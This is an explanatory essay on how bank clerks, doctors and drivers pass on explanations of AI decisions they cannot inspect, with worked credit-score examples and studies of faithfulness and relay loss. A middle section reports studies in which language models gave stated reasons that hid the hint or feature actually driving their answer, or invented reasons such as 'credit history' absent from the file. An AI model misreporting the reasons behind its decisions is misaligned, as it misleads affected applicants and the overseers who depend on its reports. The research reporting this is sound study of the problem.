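# Explanations of AI decisions passed on by staff who do not understand the model

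## Who stands between an AI decision and the person it affects

Organisations use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, which job applicants reach an interview and which patients see a specialist. The people affected usually deal with a bank clerk, recruiter, caseworker or nurse rather than the system itself. This person tells them the result and, if asked, the reasons for it. These staff did not build the model, which is a program fitted to records of past cases that turns an application into a score or a verdict. They usually cannot examine how it works, so they have to take the explanation on trust when they pass it on.

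Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *'Let Me Explain'*, followed loan consultants at a large German bank between 2019 and 2025. In 2017 management had handed loan decisions to an AI tool. The consultant sits with the customer, types in the customer's data and clicks "make a decision". The screen then shows either an approval with its terms or a rejection with a single page of bullet points summarising the reasons. One consultant was baffled that the tool could turn down someone with an above-average income and no debts. The page gave the reason as "unstable financial situation". The consultant did not know what that meant and could not overrule the decision, but still had to explain it to the customer.

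### The links in the chain

A developer built the model, and a deploying organisation, here the bank, chose to use it and wrote the rules around it. The page of bullet points is the *explanation output*, which is whatever the system gives staff as its reasons. In other systems it may be a chart, a heat map or a paragraph of text. The consultant is the *intermediary*, the person who tells someone about an AI decision without having built the model or being able to inspect it. The customer is the *recipient*, the person who is affected by the decision and receives the explanation.

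An AI decision often passes through more than one system before staff relay it. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes a lending process in which an outside credit bureau typically computes a score first. The bank then feeds that score into its own "traffic light" model, which estimates the risk of default. The clerk at the front desk relays a result produced by two systems from two organisations, and HIIG found no person or institution with a full view of the process. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out that even the lender using a scoring model has limited ability to tell whether a given score is wrong and to correct it.

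HIIG cautions that most systems now used for credit checks run on fixed if-then rules and that adaptive AI is still uncommon there. Some of the bank employees it interviewed did not know which kind they were working with. This makes little difference to the customer at the counter, since a clerk in that position can explain neither. It does matter whether someone further up could answer if the clerk called to ask, and with a written rule, somebody can look it up.

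The same arrangement exists outside banks. For *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers at Shucle, a South Korean service that pools several passengers in one vehicle. Software chooses the route and the order of stops, and passengers taken on a detour ask the driver why. The drivers have little access to the software's logic, so they build an answer from what they can see and remember. One driver points to something he can see, telling passengers that somebody else has joined the ride. Another says the route is the most efficient one overall, a claim nobody in the car can check. Sohn and colleagues suggest that staff who deliver automated loan refusals do the same kind of work, though they interviewed no bank staff.

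Two things can go wrong along such a chain. First, the explanation output may misdescribe the model. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what actually drove the model's result, and it is never safe to assume. Mayer and colleagues, for example, describe the German bank's one-page summary as only approximating why the tool rejected a loan. Second, the intermediary may drop or change part of the output. *Relay loss* is the share of an explanation's content that disappears or changes when one person passes it to another. Either problem can occur without the other, since a clerk may garble a faithful list of reasons or repeat an unfaithful one word for word.

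### What an intermediary may know

"Understanding the decision" covers at least three kinds of knowledge, and most of the confusion about what staff can explain comes from not distinguishing between them.

An intermediary nearly always knows the result, such as "refused", "flagged" or "ranked fourteenth", and often knows the listed reasons, as the consultant did. This is different from knowing how the model behaves across cases: how often it errs and for whom, which changes in the data would change the result, and what sort of applicant differs so much from past cases that the output deserves little confidence.

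That last kind of knowledge cannot come from a page about one customer, as Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Developers normally establish a model's reliability by counting its errors on cases kept out of its training. The count is a good estimate of how the model will perform in use if the test set is large enough and future cases resemble the tested ones. The evidence is therefore a track record, to which individual decisions matter little. Huang and Grote conclude that experts have to produce this evidence and that laypeople can only receive an assurance that it exists. They use "laypeople" to mean the people whom decisions affect, but a loan consultant is in much the same position.

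The phrase "unstable financial situation" might be an error, or it might stand for something sensible, such as monthly spending that swings up and down, which the bank's consultants used to treat as a warning sign themselves. The phrase alone won't settle which it is, but seeing how the tool treats a few hundred similar customers might. In *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), a US loan officer had two clients in very similar circumstances, one approved and one refused, and could offer only an apology. A radiologist in the same study said it would have helped to get a notice that the software may do badly at finding a bleed on a particular scan, for example because of the thickness of the image slices or because the patient's data do not match the training data.

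Staff can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. A nurse may know from a leaflet that a system rarely misses a cancer but have no idea why it cleared this mole. The loan consultant has a reason for the decision about this customer but no track record to judge it by.

### What a recipient may want an explanation for

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what the recipient wants to do with it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three uses, which later work has largely kept: understanding why the decision was made, contesting it, and learning what to change to get a different result next time. Laypeople name much the same uses on their own. Participants in the research reported in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) wanted explanations so that they could correct wrong data behind a poor credit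 score, prepare an appeal, expose discrimination in the screening of job applications, or manage their money differently.

Wachter and colleagues proposed to serve all three uses with the *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to differ, with everything else unchanged, for the decision to be different. In their example, a lender tells a refused applicant that their annual income was £30,000 and that they would have been accepted at £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. Anyone who can run altered applications through the model can produce one without examining its inner workings. The main alternative is *feature attribution*, which divides a model's result among its inputs and shows the size of each one's positive or negative contribution. Low income might count against an applicant, for example, and a long-held job in their favour. An attribution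 shows which inputs counted, but it does not by itself tell the applicant how large a change would have reversed the decision.

Huang and Grote doubt that a single counterfactual can serve both someone who wants a different result next time and someone who wants to contest a refusal as discriminatory. The first needs to hear about things a person can change, such as income or work experience, while the second needs to hear about traits that should never have counted, such as race, sex or age, which people cannot readily change. Testing one trait at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might refuse a woman who is not white, still refuse her if her record were changed only to "white" or only to "man", and accept her if both changes were made. To rule out discrimination, somebody has to test every combination of changes. Three such traits give seven combinations and ten give 1,023, even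 if each trait has only one alternative value.

The argument is sound for discrimination, but it doesn't cover every ground for complaint. If the applicant in the £30,000 example actually earns £45,000 and somebody mistyped the figure, the sentence meant as advice exposes the error. Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way of finding faulty data, which seems right in general, since the sentence helps only if it happens to mention the faulty item. An experiment by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, points to a similar trade-off with a style of explanation it calls "data-centric". This style helped people challenge errors in an algorithm's logic, such as its failure to use a relevant fact about the consumer, but made them worse at noticing incorrect input data.

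Contesting a decision also changes the relationship between the applicant and the clerk. Advice about next time is cooperative, because the applicant accepts the refusal and the clerk would like to help. A challenge, as Huang and Grote stress, is adversarial, because it starts from the suspicion that the decision was wrong, and an organisation may prefer that nobody find the error. They count an explanation as useful if it gives enough information to trigger a review, even if not enough to overturn the decision. But an applicant who asks a bank clerk for that information is still asking an employee of the bank whose decision they want to challenge.

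### Systems that advise and systems that decide

So far "intermediary" has covered people in rather different positions. Lee and colleagues separate them by asking who issues the decision that matters (they call this authority) and who has to justify it and live with the consequences (accountability). They interviewed 16 US workers at their workplaces: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people whose work an AI system schedules or steers. Where the system is an *assistant*, it suggests a diagnosis or flags an anomaly, and the worker decides and answers for the decision. Where the system is an *arbiter*, it decides, and the worker explains. (They add a third role, "manager", for systems that direct the worker's own tasks.)

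Decisions are harder to explain in the arbiter role. A doctor who consults software and then chooses a treatment can give the patient the doctor's own reasons, and these are reasons for the decision because the doctor made it. A loan consultant's own reasons cannot explain a refusal, because they did not produce it. The consultant can also do little to correct the decision, since bankers in the study knew of bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters but had few ways to enter that context. Most explanation tools are designed for the person using the software, but in the arbiter role the person who needs the explanation is the one affected by the decision.

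The 16 interviews are quite strong support for the distinction itself, since it rests on who decides and who explains. They are weaker evidence of how much harder the arbiter role is. Every arbiter in the study was a loan system, so the effect of the role can't be separated from the effect of working in a bank, and none of the interviews were with customers.

A system's role can also change. In HIIG's traffic-light process, green and red results are final for the front desk, so the system acts as an arbiter. A yellow result sends the file to a risk analyst, who reviews it and decides, so the same system acts as an assistant. Habit can also change the role. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that the team starts from the AI recommendation and that anyone who disagrees has to explain why. People still formally make the decisions in that office, but if a recruiter goes along with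 the system and then gives a candidate their own reasons, that explanation may be no more accurate than the loan consultant's.

Research on explainable AI was slow to consider staff who only relay a decision, though the three publications discussed here describe the assistant role well enough. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts everyone around a machine learning system into six roles. In its loan example, the counter staff are "operators", and a note adds that such an employee "simply communicates the decision to the applicant". The paper's account of what operators need covers passing information to the people who decide, but not facing the applicant. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) lists four groups who want explanations (decision makers, affected people, regulators and builders) and puts loan officers among the decision makers. Official guidance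 had the same gap. A 2019 draft of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, defined an "implementer" only for decisions that are not fully automated.

### Why a doctor may be in either position

In Lee and colleagues' sample, the assistant role was typical of medicine, but outside that sample one device can put clinicians in both positions. DERM is software that examines magnified photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows the English health service to use it for three years while hospitals gather evidence, and NICE left that recommendation unchanged when it reviewed the guidance in March 2026. If DERM labels a lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case and decides what to do. If it labels the lesion benign, the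 patient can leave the urgent pathway on that label alone and receives the result with advice to keep watching the spot.

A hospital may instead have a clinician check the result, which is called a "second read". NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider starting this way and to move to autonomous use once they trust their own practice. It recommends continuing the second read throughout the three years for patients with black or brown skin, because they make up fewer of the cases so far. Two patients at the same clinic may therefore have their moles cleared differently, one by software and a clinician and the other by software alone. Lay members of NICE's committee feared that patients cleared by software alone would distrust the result and go back to their GP practice. The GP or nurse there would then have to explain a result that no clinician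 had reached.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised software, now sold as LumineticsCore, that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. Digital Diagnostics' *The FDA just opened the door to let AI make medical decisions* reproduces a statement that it was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. According to Retinal Physician, three such systems now have FDA approval.

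AI tools with the same official label can leave doctors in different roles. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's guide to naming AI services in billing codes, classifies software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, and divides autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must accept or reject it. This software is still an assistant in Lee and colleagues' sense, although the guide classifies it as autonomous. At Level III, the software starts managing the patient's care and continues unless a physician intervenes, which makes it much closer to an arbiter.

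### The questions that follow

What do systems actually give staff as reasons, and how faithful are those reasons to the model? How much drops out, and how much creeps in, when one person repeats them to another? Hospitals have an older version of the problem in *delegated consent*, where someone other than the clinician who will perform a procedure obtains the patient's agreement to it. Do patients learn what they need to know that way? Why do people who do not understand a result sometimes sound certain about it, and what do staff say when the output makes no sense to them? (Some of the German consultants turned to *masking*: they hid the system's output and gave customers reasons drawn from their own experience.)

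It is not obvious that a person can pass on an explanation without understanding it, as they can a telephone number. The law has to take some view of this, since it must decide whether an organisation can meet a duty to explain through staff who cannot inspect the model, and who is liable when what they say is wrong. If organisations continue to relay explanations this way, they will also need safeguards to keep them accurate. One candidate from medicine is *teach-back*, in which staff ask recipients to restate what they have heard and correct any mistakes. This can catch a customer's misunderstanding, but it is unclear whether it can catch the clerk's.

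## What the system gives staff to pass on, and how closely it matches the model

One program scores the applicant, and a second program usually works out the reasons shown on the clerk's screen, normally after the decision. With a very simple model, a person can work out the reasons by hand, which is a good way to see what each kind of explanation contains and leaves out.

### A credit score worked by hand

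Take an invented bank that approves loans at 620 points and scores applicants with this formula:

Score = 540 + 1.5 × income (in thousands of pounds) + months in current job − 20 × overdrafts in the past year

The average applicant earns £40,000, has spent 48 months in the job and has had one overdraft. This applicant scores 628 points, and the bank approves the application. Ana, a customer, earns £60,000, started her job 10 months ago and has had three overdrafts. She scores 580, and the bank refuses her.

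| | Average applicant | Ana | Effect on Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £40,000 | £60,000 | +30 |
| Months in job | 48 | 10 | −38 |
| Overdrafts | 1 | 3 | −40 |
| Score | 628 | 580 | −48 |

The right-hand column is a feature attribution. Each figure is the difference between Ana and the average applicant on one input, multiplied by the points that input carries. The three figures add up to −48, the whole gap between the two scores, because the formula is the entire model.

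Lenders have long used *reason codes* to explain scores. The lender keeps a list of standard phrases, one for each factor, and prints the phrases for the factors that lowered the applicant's score most. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's guidance on refusal notices, accepts two ways of picking these factors. The lender can choose those on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The guidance suggests giving no more than four reasons. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Ana's notice might therefore list "overdrafts" and "length of employment", and she would learn which two factors mattered most but not how much each one lowered her score.

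To find a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for a change to one input that brings the score up to 620. Ana is 40 points short, so cutting her overdrafts from three to one would have been just enough. Having 50 months in her job or an income of about £86,700 would also have been just enough. All three statements are true of the model, and somebody has to choose which one she hears. Developers often look for the smallest change, but they can't use the formula to decide whether two overdrafts are a smaller change than 40 months.

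### What "unstable financial situation" leaves out

Suppose Ana's bank printed only "unstable financial situation", as the German bank's one-page summary did. The phrase would not be false, since a new job and three overdrafts both suggest instability. But Ana could not learn from it that two things counted against her about equally, that her income helped, or that she would have got the loan with two fewer overdrafts. These details are lost before the clerk speaks to her, so their absence is not relay loss.

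The phrase would fit a very different customer, Ben, just as well. He earns £20,000, has been in his job for six months and has had no overdrafts, which gives him a score of 576. Compared with the average applicant, he loses 30 points for his income and 42 for his short time in the job, and gains 20 for having no overdrafts. Avoiding overdrafts is the best advice anyone could give Ana, but it is useless to Ben because he has had none.

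A clerk who has only the phrase may guess that it means "low income", since most people expect a lender to look at income. That guess is wrong for Ana, who earns £20,000 more than the average applicant and gained 30 points for it. If she believes the clerk, she may wait for a pay rise of nearly £27,000 before applying again, and she has no reason to check her overdraft record. If two of the three overdrafts were the bank's mistake, her correct score was 620 and she should have had the loan.

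### Sharing out a result when inputs interact

The invented formula subtracts 20 points for an overdraft, whatever the applicant earns. In machine learning models, the effect of one input often depends on the others, which makes it less obvious how to divide the result among them.

The usual method is the *Shapley value*, from game theory. The software starts with a reference applicant, switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the result. The order of switching can affect these amounts, so the method averages them over every possible order. For Ana, every order gives the same +30, −38 and −40.

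*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example where the order does matter. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. When the method switches the interacting factors one at a time, the first adds nothing and the second adds the full 4, so on average each gets 2. A notice with room for two reasons then lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting missed payments or inquiries would. If the lender had misrecorded the applicant's credit use, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

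The attributions also depend on the choice of reference applicant. Here is Ana again, compared with three different people:

| Reference applicant | Income | Months in job | Overdrafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: £40,000, 48 months, one overdraft (628) | +30 | −38 | −40 |
| Just passes: £30,000, 55 months, one overdraft (620) | +45 | −45 | −40 |
| Strong: £70,000, 90 months, no overdrafts (735) | −15 | −80 | −60 |

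Ana and the model are the same in every row, but her main problem is overdrafts in the first row and her short time in the job in the other two. In the last row, her income also counts against her. A notice listing three reasons based on that row's reference would include income, and a clerk who told her so would be repeating the notice correctly.

The strong reference is realistic. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley method for refusal notices and illustrated it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input. Their method also allows other references, and Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the pass mark, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused this person rather than approving them. That seems right, but a customer who hears "your income counted against you" cannot tell whom the software compared them with.

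### Heat maps

When the input is a photograph or a scan, the software produces a heat map that colours the parts of the image that most affected the result, since a list of thousands of pixels would be no help. Some methods calculate how much the result would change if each pixel changed slightly, and others cover patches of the image and rerun the model. The heat map shows where the model was sensitive, but not what it responded to there. A bright patch over a mole could reflect the mole's colour, its edge or a hair lying across it, so a nurse who explains the map to a patient has to supply the cause themselves.

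*Beyond Explainability*, a student article by Hackstadt from Santa Clara University's ethics centre, summarises two further complaints based on other people's findings. Changes to the picture that are too small to see can alter the map, and some maps don't depend on the model at all. A developer can check the second complaint by scrambling the model's learned values and drawing the map again. If the same areas light up, the map was showing features of the picture.

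### Methods that disagree

Ana's attributions are exact, but for a complex model, software usually has to estimate them. Three inputs can be switched in six orders and seventeen in about 356 trillion, so SHAP, a widely used family of programs for Shapley values, often works from a random sample. LIME, the best-known alternative, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula, much like the invented bank's, to the results. That formula approximates the model only for applicants similar to this one.

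Explanation methods that use random sampling can give different attributions when run again on the same model and input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports this for LIME and for KernelSHAP, one of the sampling versions of SHAP.

Changing the explanation method can matter more. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a credit model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and ranked its inputs with both SHAP and LIME, averaging over a sample of applicants. The two rankings shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three. The input ranked first by LIME, whether the applicant owned a home outright, was eleventh under SHAP. In *XALIGN* (2026), another comparison on credit data, three methods agreed on strong factors such as the size and length of the loan but differed on age. Being in several of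 the middle and older age groups had a clear effect according to TreeSHAP and LIME but almost none according to KernelSHAP, even though TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because many of the methods calculate different quantities and shouldn't be expected to match. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point and cites an earlier comparison of six methods, in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5 (1 would mean an identical order). This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help the customer, who gets one list and isn't told which quantity it measures.

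A developer cannot simply measure which explanation is more faithful, because tests of faithfulness also give conflicting results. One common test keeps only the listed reasons and checks whether the result stays the same, while another removes them and checks whether it changes. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Ana's case shows that the tests can give different results when they are applied to the decision. Suppose her notice lists only "length of employment". An otherwise average applicant with 10 months in the job would score 590 and miss the loan, so this reason is enough for a refusal by itself, and the notice passes the first test. But if Ana had the average 48 months, her score would rise only to 618 and the bank would still refuse her, so the notice fails the second test. Shanklin and colleagues conclude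 that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. Ana wants to know what would have got her the loan, so the second test is closer to her question.

Even an attribution that matches the model well can mislead about the decision. Pratama and Tseng's data include a loan grade from A to G, which they say partly reflects the applicant's past defaults. Their model relies heavily on the grade, so past default itself ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs. A list of reasons from this model would probably leave out an old default even if it caused the applicant's poor grade. The same can happen wherever one system feeds another, as when a bank's model uses a credit bureau's score.

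Clerks can't easily make up for this with experience either. In the same model, income raised the estimated risk for about half the applicants in the sample and lowered it for the rest, so a clerk who has seen a hundred refusals can't tell from them whether income raised or lowered the next customer's estimated risk. Much of this variation may be sensible, since the same income can be ample for a small loan and too low for a large one.

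### When a language model writes up the reasons

Few customers or loan officers want to read a column of signed numbers, so a popular proposal is to have a language model turn the numbers into a short paragraph.

Pratama and Tseng built a system of this kind. They gave the language model only the four largest factors in each case, which on average carried 72.3% of the total attribution. They then closely checked one paragraph it wrote. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture, and the credit model put the chance of default at 94%. The size of the loan was the largest factor, nearly three times the next, but the paragraph did not mention it. The paragraph explained the high risk by the applicant's age, income, housing and purpose for the loan, although according to the attributions, age, income and purpose had all lowered the risk.

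This repeats the clerk's "low income" guess, although the software had the correct figures. Pratama and Tseng think the language model fell back on general assumptions about credit, such as that venture loans are risky. That could explain the mistake about the loan's purpose, but it explains the income mistake poorly, because general assumptions about credit should have made $92,000 count in the applicant's favour. They audited a single case, using a small model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the result can't show how often such mistakes happen. It does show that a model can make them even when it is given correct inputs and told to stick to them.

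### When the language model makes the decision

An organisation can also use a language model to decide the case and give reasons in the same reply. These reasons may not match what led to the decision, even though they come from the same system, because the model generates them in the same way as any other text.

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning matches how it reached its answer by adding something to the input that changes the answer, such as a hint, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study, hints that changed the answer appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. Hints that changed the answer appeared in the reasoning between 39.7%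 and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

In a keyword search, words acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning that these models produce before they answer, but in only 28.6% of the answers themselves. This result is more worrying for anyone relaying an explanation, because staff who see only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. Keyword searches are crude, and Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but the gap here is about 59 points.

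Exam questions with planted hints are very different from loan decisions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They used 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered no to both versions of a question about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Its explanation for one version compared hemispheres, while its explanation for the other was that places on different continents can't be compared in this way. The share of pairs with such systematic contradictions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. So the problem can be very rare on simple factual questions, at least in the better models.

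In decisions about people, a model's stated reasons can more easily differ from what drove the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on loans, job interviews and university places. The researchers' software wrote paired versions of each application that differed in one feature, then looked for features that changed decisions but that the models seldom gave as a reason. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave them a minority religion. Where the decision flipped, the stated reasons mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, the model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio when it approved the loan. A careful clerk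 could confirm that the ratio matched the file and still pass on a reason that had not decided the case.

Reason codes do not remove the problem. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), four small open models reviewed 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had refused. They reviewed each application twice, once with its original neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income, and chose from nine standard codes whenever they refused it. Mistral-7B refused both versions at almost the same rate. But among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it refused both times, it chose the code "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions. The applications contained no credit history, yet a model specialised in finance gave "credit history" as a reason in about half of its refusals for Black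 neighbourhoods in Georgia, and somewhat less often when the neighbourhood was changed to a mostly white one.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that real underwriters have more information, and that the missing data may have made the models rely on the neighbourhood. But the missing data does not justify an invented reason. A clerk who reads "credit history" off the screen would naturally assume that the model had been given one.

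Some false reasons are easier to catch because staff can check them against the file. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between short profiles, mostly of films and people, and to say what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific answers, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. If a recruiter's screen displayed "no degree listed" as the reason for rejecting an applicant, the recruiter could look at the CV. This takes no knowledge of the model, but it works only for claims about what the file contains. It can't show whether the model would have decided differently if the file had been different.

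### Better than nothing, with exceptions

Stated reasons still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict its answer to a similar one. The study used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, with other language models as the observers. Seeing the explanation removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' mistakes. Explanations from the model itself helped slightly more than explanations another model had written for the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about how it decides.

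But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes reversed, it swerved into the men, although an observer who believed that principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

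There are signs of improvement. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention influential hints significantly more often than other models do. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested counterfactuals that models wrote for their own answers. The share that changed the answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues, however, saw no clear trend with size among the commercial models they tested. A clerk also cannot tell from an average rate, however good, whether the explanation on the screen is misleading.

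### What the developer can find out

A clerk who doubts a reason might call one of the system's developers. At Ana's bank, the developer could settle the doubt by reading her three figures off the formula. The developer of a model like Pratama and Tseng's could run SHAP or LIME, but the order of the reasons would depend on which one they ran.

A language model has no list of reasons for staff to look up, and asking it to explain itself again only produces more text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same input can produce a different answer and explanation on another run. A frank tone is not evidence of reliability either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models guess which text a teenager had written and then explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical and often wrote about its own stereotyping, but it also had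 the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when the models judged independently.

A developer can show that a detail of an application mattered by changing it and running the application again, as Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues did with religion. But somebody has to suspect that detail first. Developers have had few ways to check the stated reasons in general. Anthropic wrote in a 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

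Often nobody in the chain can directly see why the model decided as it did, which limits what even a perfect intermediary can pass on. A clerk who accurately repeated all four of Pratama and Tseng's factors would convey less than three quarters of the attribution. Reading out the paragraph about the $92,000 loan word for word would give the applicant three reasons that pointed the wrong way.

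## What is lost when information passes from person to person

Even when the screen shows the right reasons, staff still have to pass them on to the customer. Researchers have measured what people drop, change and add when they pass information on. Usually, one person receives the original and tells a second, who tells a third, and the researchers compare the result with the original. The experiments described here used patients' details, medical research, news and economic forecasts rather than AI decisions, so they are indirect evidence, but they show what happens to a message when nobody in the chain is trying to distort it.

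### Twelve patients and five handovers

Bhabra and colleagues (2007), in *An Experimental Comparison of Handover Methods*, studied handovers, in which a doctor finishing a hospital shift tells the next doctor about the patients. They invented 12 patients with 20 facts each and had five doctors pass the details along using speech alone, speech with notes, or a printed sheet.

| Method | Facts left after one handover | Facts left after five | Average survival per handover | Average over the last four |
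|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | 33% | 2.5% | 48% | 52% |
| Speech with notes | 92% | 85.5% | 97% | 98% |
| Printed sheet | 100% | 99% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The first two columns of figures are the results, and the other two are calculated from them. When doctors used speech alone, about seven of a patient's 20 facts were left after one handover, a relay loss of 67%. After five handovers, an average of half a fact per patient was left, a loss of 97.5%. Doctors lost important facts about as often as minor ones.

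If the same share of facts, r, survives every spoken handover, the share left after five is r⁵. Since r⁵ = 0.025, the average share kept at each handover is about 0.48. On that assumption, 48% of the facts would be left after one handover, then 23%, 11%, 5% and 2.5%.

The doctors lost facts less evenly. Only 33% were left after the first handover, so an average of about 52% must have survived each of the other four. The notes show the same pattern on a smaller scale. This is probably because the first listener has the most to remember, and because the facts that are hardest to remember go first, which leaves later listeners with a shorter list of more memorable ones. A constant rate is therefore only a rough model. Assuming that 48% survive each handover underestimates the loss at the first one, while applying the 33% to all five predicts that only 0.4% of the facts survive, about a sixth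 of what the doctors managed.

A clerk explaining a refusal has much less to remember than 20 facts about each of 12 patients. The US guidance on refusal notices suggests giving no more than four reasons, and most clerks can probably remember four. But small losses add up. If each reason independently has a 92% chance of being passed on, all four are passed on only 72% of the time (0.92⁴).

### Separating relaying from shortening

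The doctors in Bhabra's study had full sets of facts to hand over. Staff who explain a decision usually also shorten the explanation, which leaves something out even when they have the original in front of them. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) presents a way to separate the information lost through shortening from the information lost through retelling.

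Researchers took 16 research abstracts from a leading medical journal, each about 2,000 characters long. In each chain, one online worker cut the abstract to 1,000 characters, another cut that summary to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and 64. Other workers summarized the original abstract directly at each of these lengths. Since both kinds of summary had the same length limits, relaying must be the cause if those from the chains are worse. The researchers collected eight summaries of each kind for every abstract and length. Raters then judged whether each summary kept a given fact in full, kept only its essence, omitted it or contradicted it.

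Summaries from the chains were worse than direct summaries, most of all on the conclusion, which readers need most. At the same length, they gave the conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often. The chains kept less important details better than they kept the conclusion. Of the facts that remained complete in the 64-character summaries, 29% in the chains were about who took part in the study, compared with 14% in the direct summaries. Conclusions made up 4% of these facts in the chains and 13% in the direct summaries.

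One of the abstracts, about coffee, suggests why. The study found that coffee drinkers were more likely to die, but that the link reversed once the researchers allowed for factors such as smoking. As the summaries in one chain got shorter, the reversal became harder to make out, and the last summary contradicted it. A worker can copy a figure, such as the number of women in a study, without understanding the rest of the text. A conclusion like the one about coffee depends on how several facts fit together, and if one worker leaves out the adjustment for smoking, the next cannot tell that it is missing without access to the original.

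An explanation of an AI decision often includes a factor that favoured the person but was outweighed by others. In the invented bank's formula, Ana's income counted in her favour, but not by enough to make up for her overdrafts and her new job. One cut turns this into "income, overdrafts and a new job", and the next person may well take that to mean that her income was too low, which reverses the meaning even though the key words are still there. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar pattern in their chains, where a key phrase was more likely to survive the next cut the further it had travelled, while a fact was less likely to. A supervisor who checked a clerk's explanation for the right terms could easily miss the change in meaning.

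Relaying did not always do harm. For each abstract and length, the researchers took the previous summary with the most complete facts and examined what the next worker wrote from it. On most kinds of fact, these workers did about as well as those who had the original, or better. A clear text of 500 characters is probably easier to summarise than 2,000 characters of medical jargon. But the workers did worse on the most important part, which was the conclusion and what treatment or habit the study was about. The researchers also chose the best summaries with hindsight, which a clerk can't do. Still, the page on the clerk's screen is itself an intermediate summary, and the finding suggests that a well-written one could help the customer more than a column of signed numbers.

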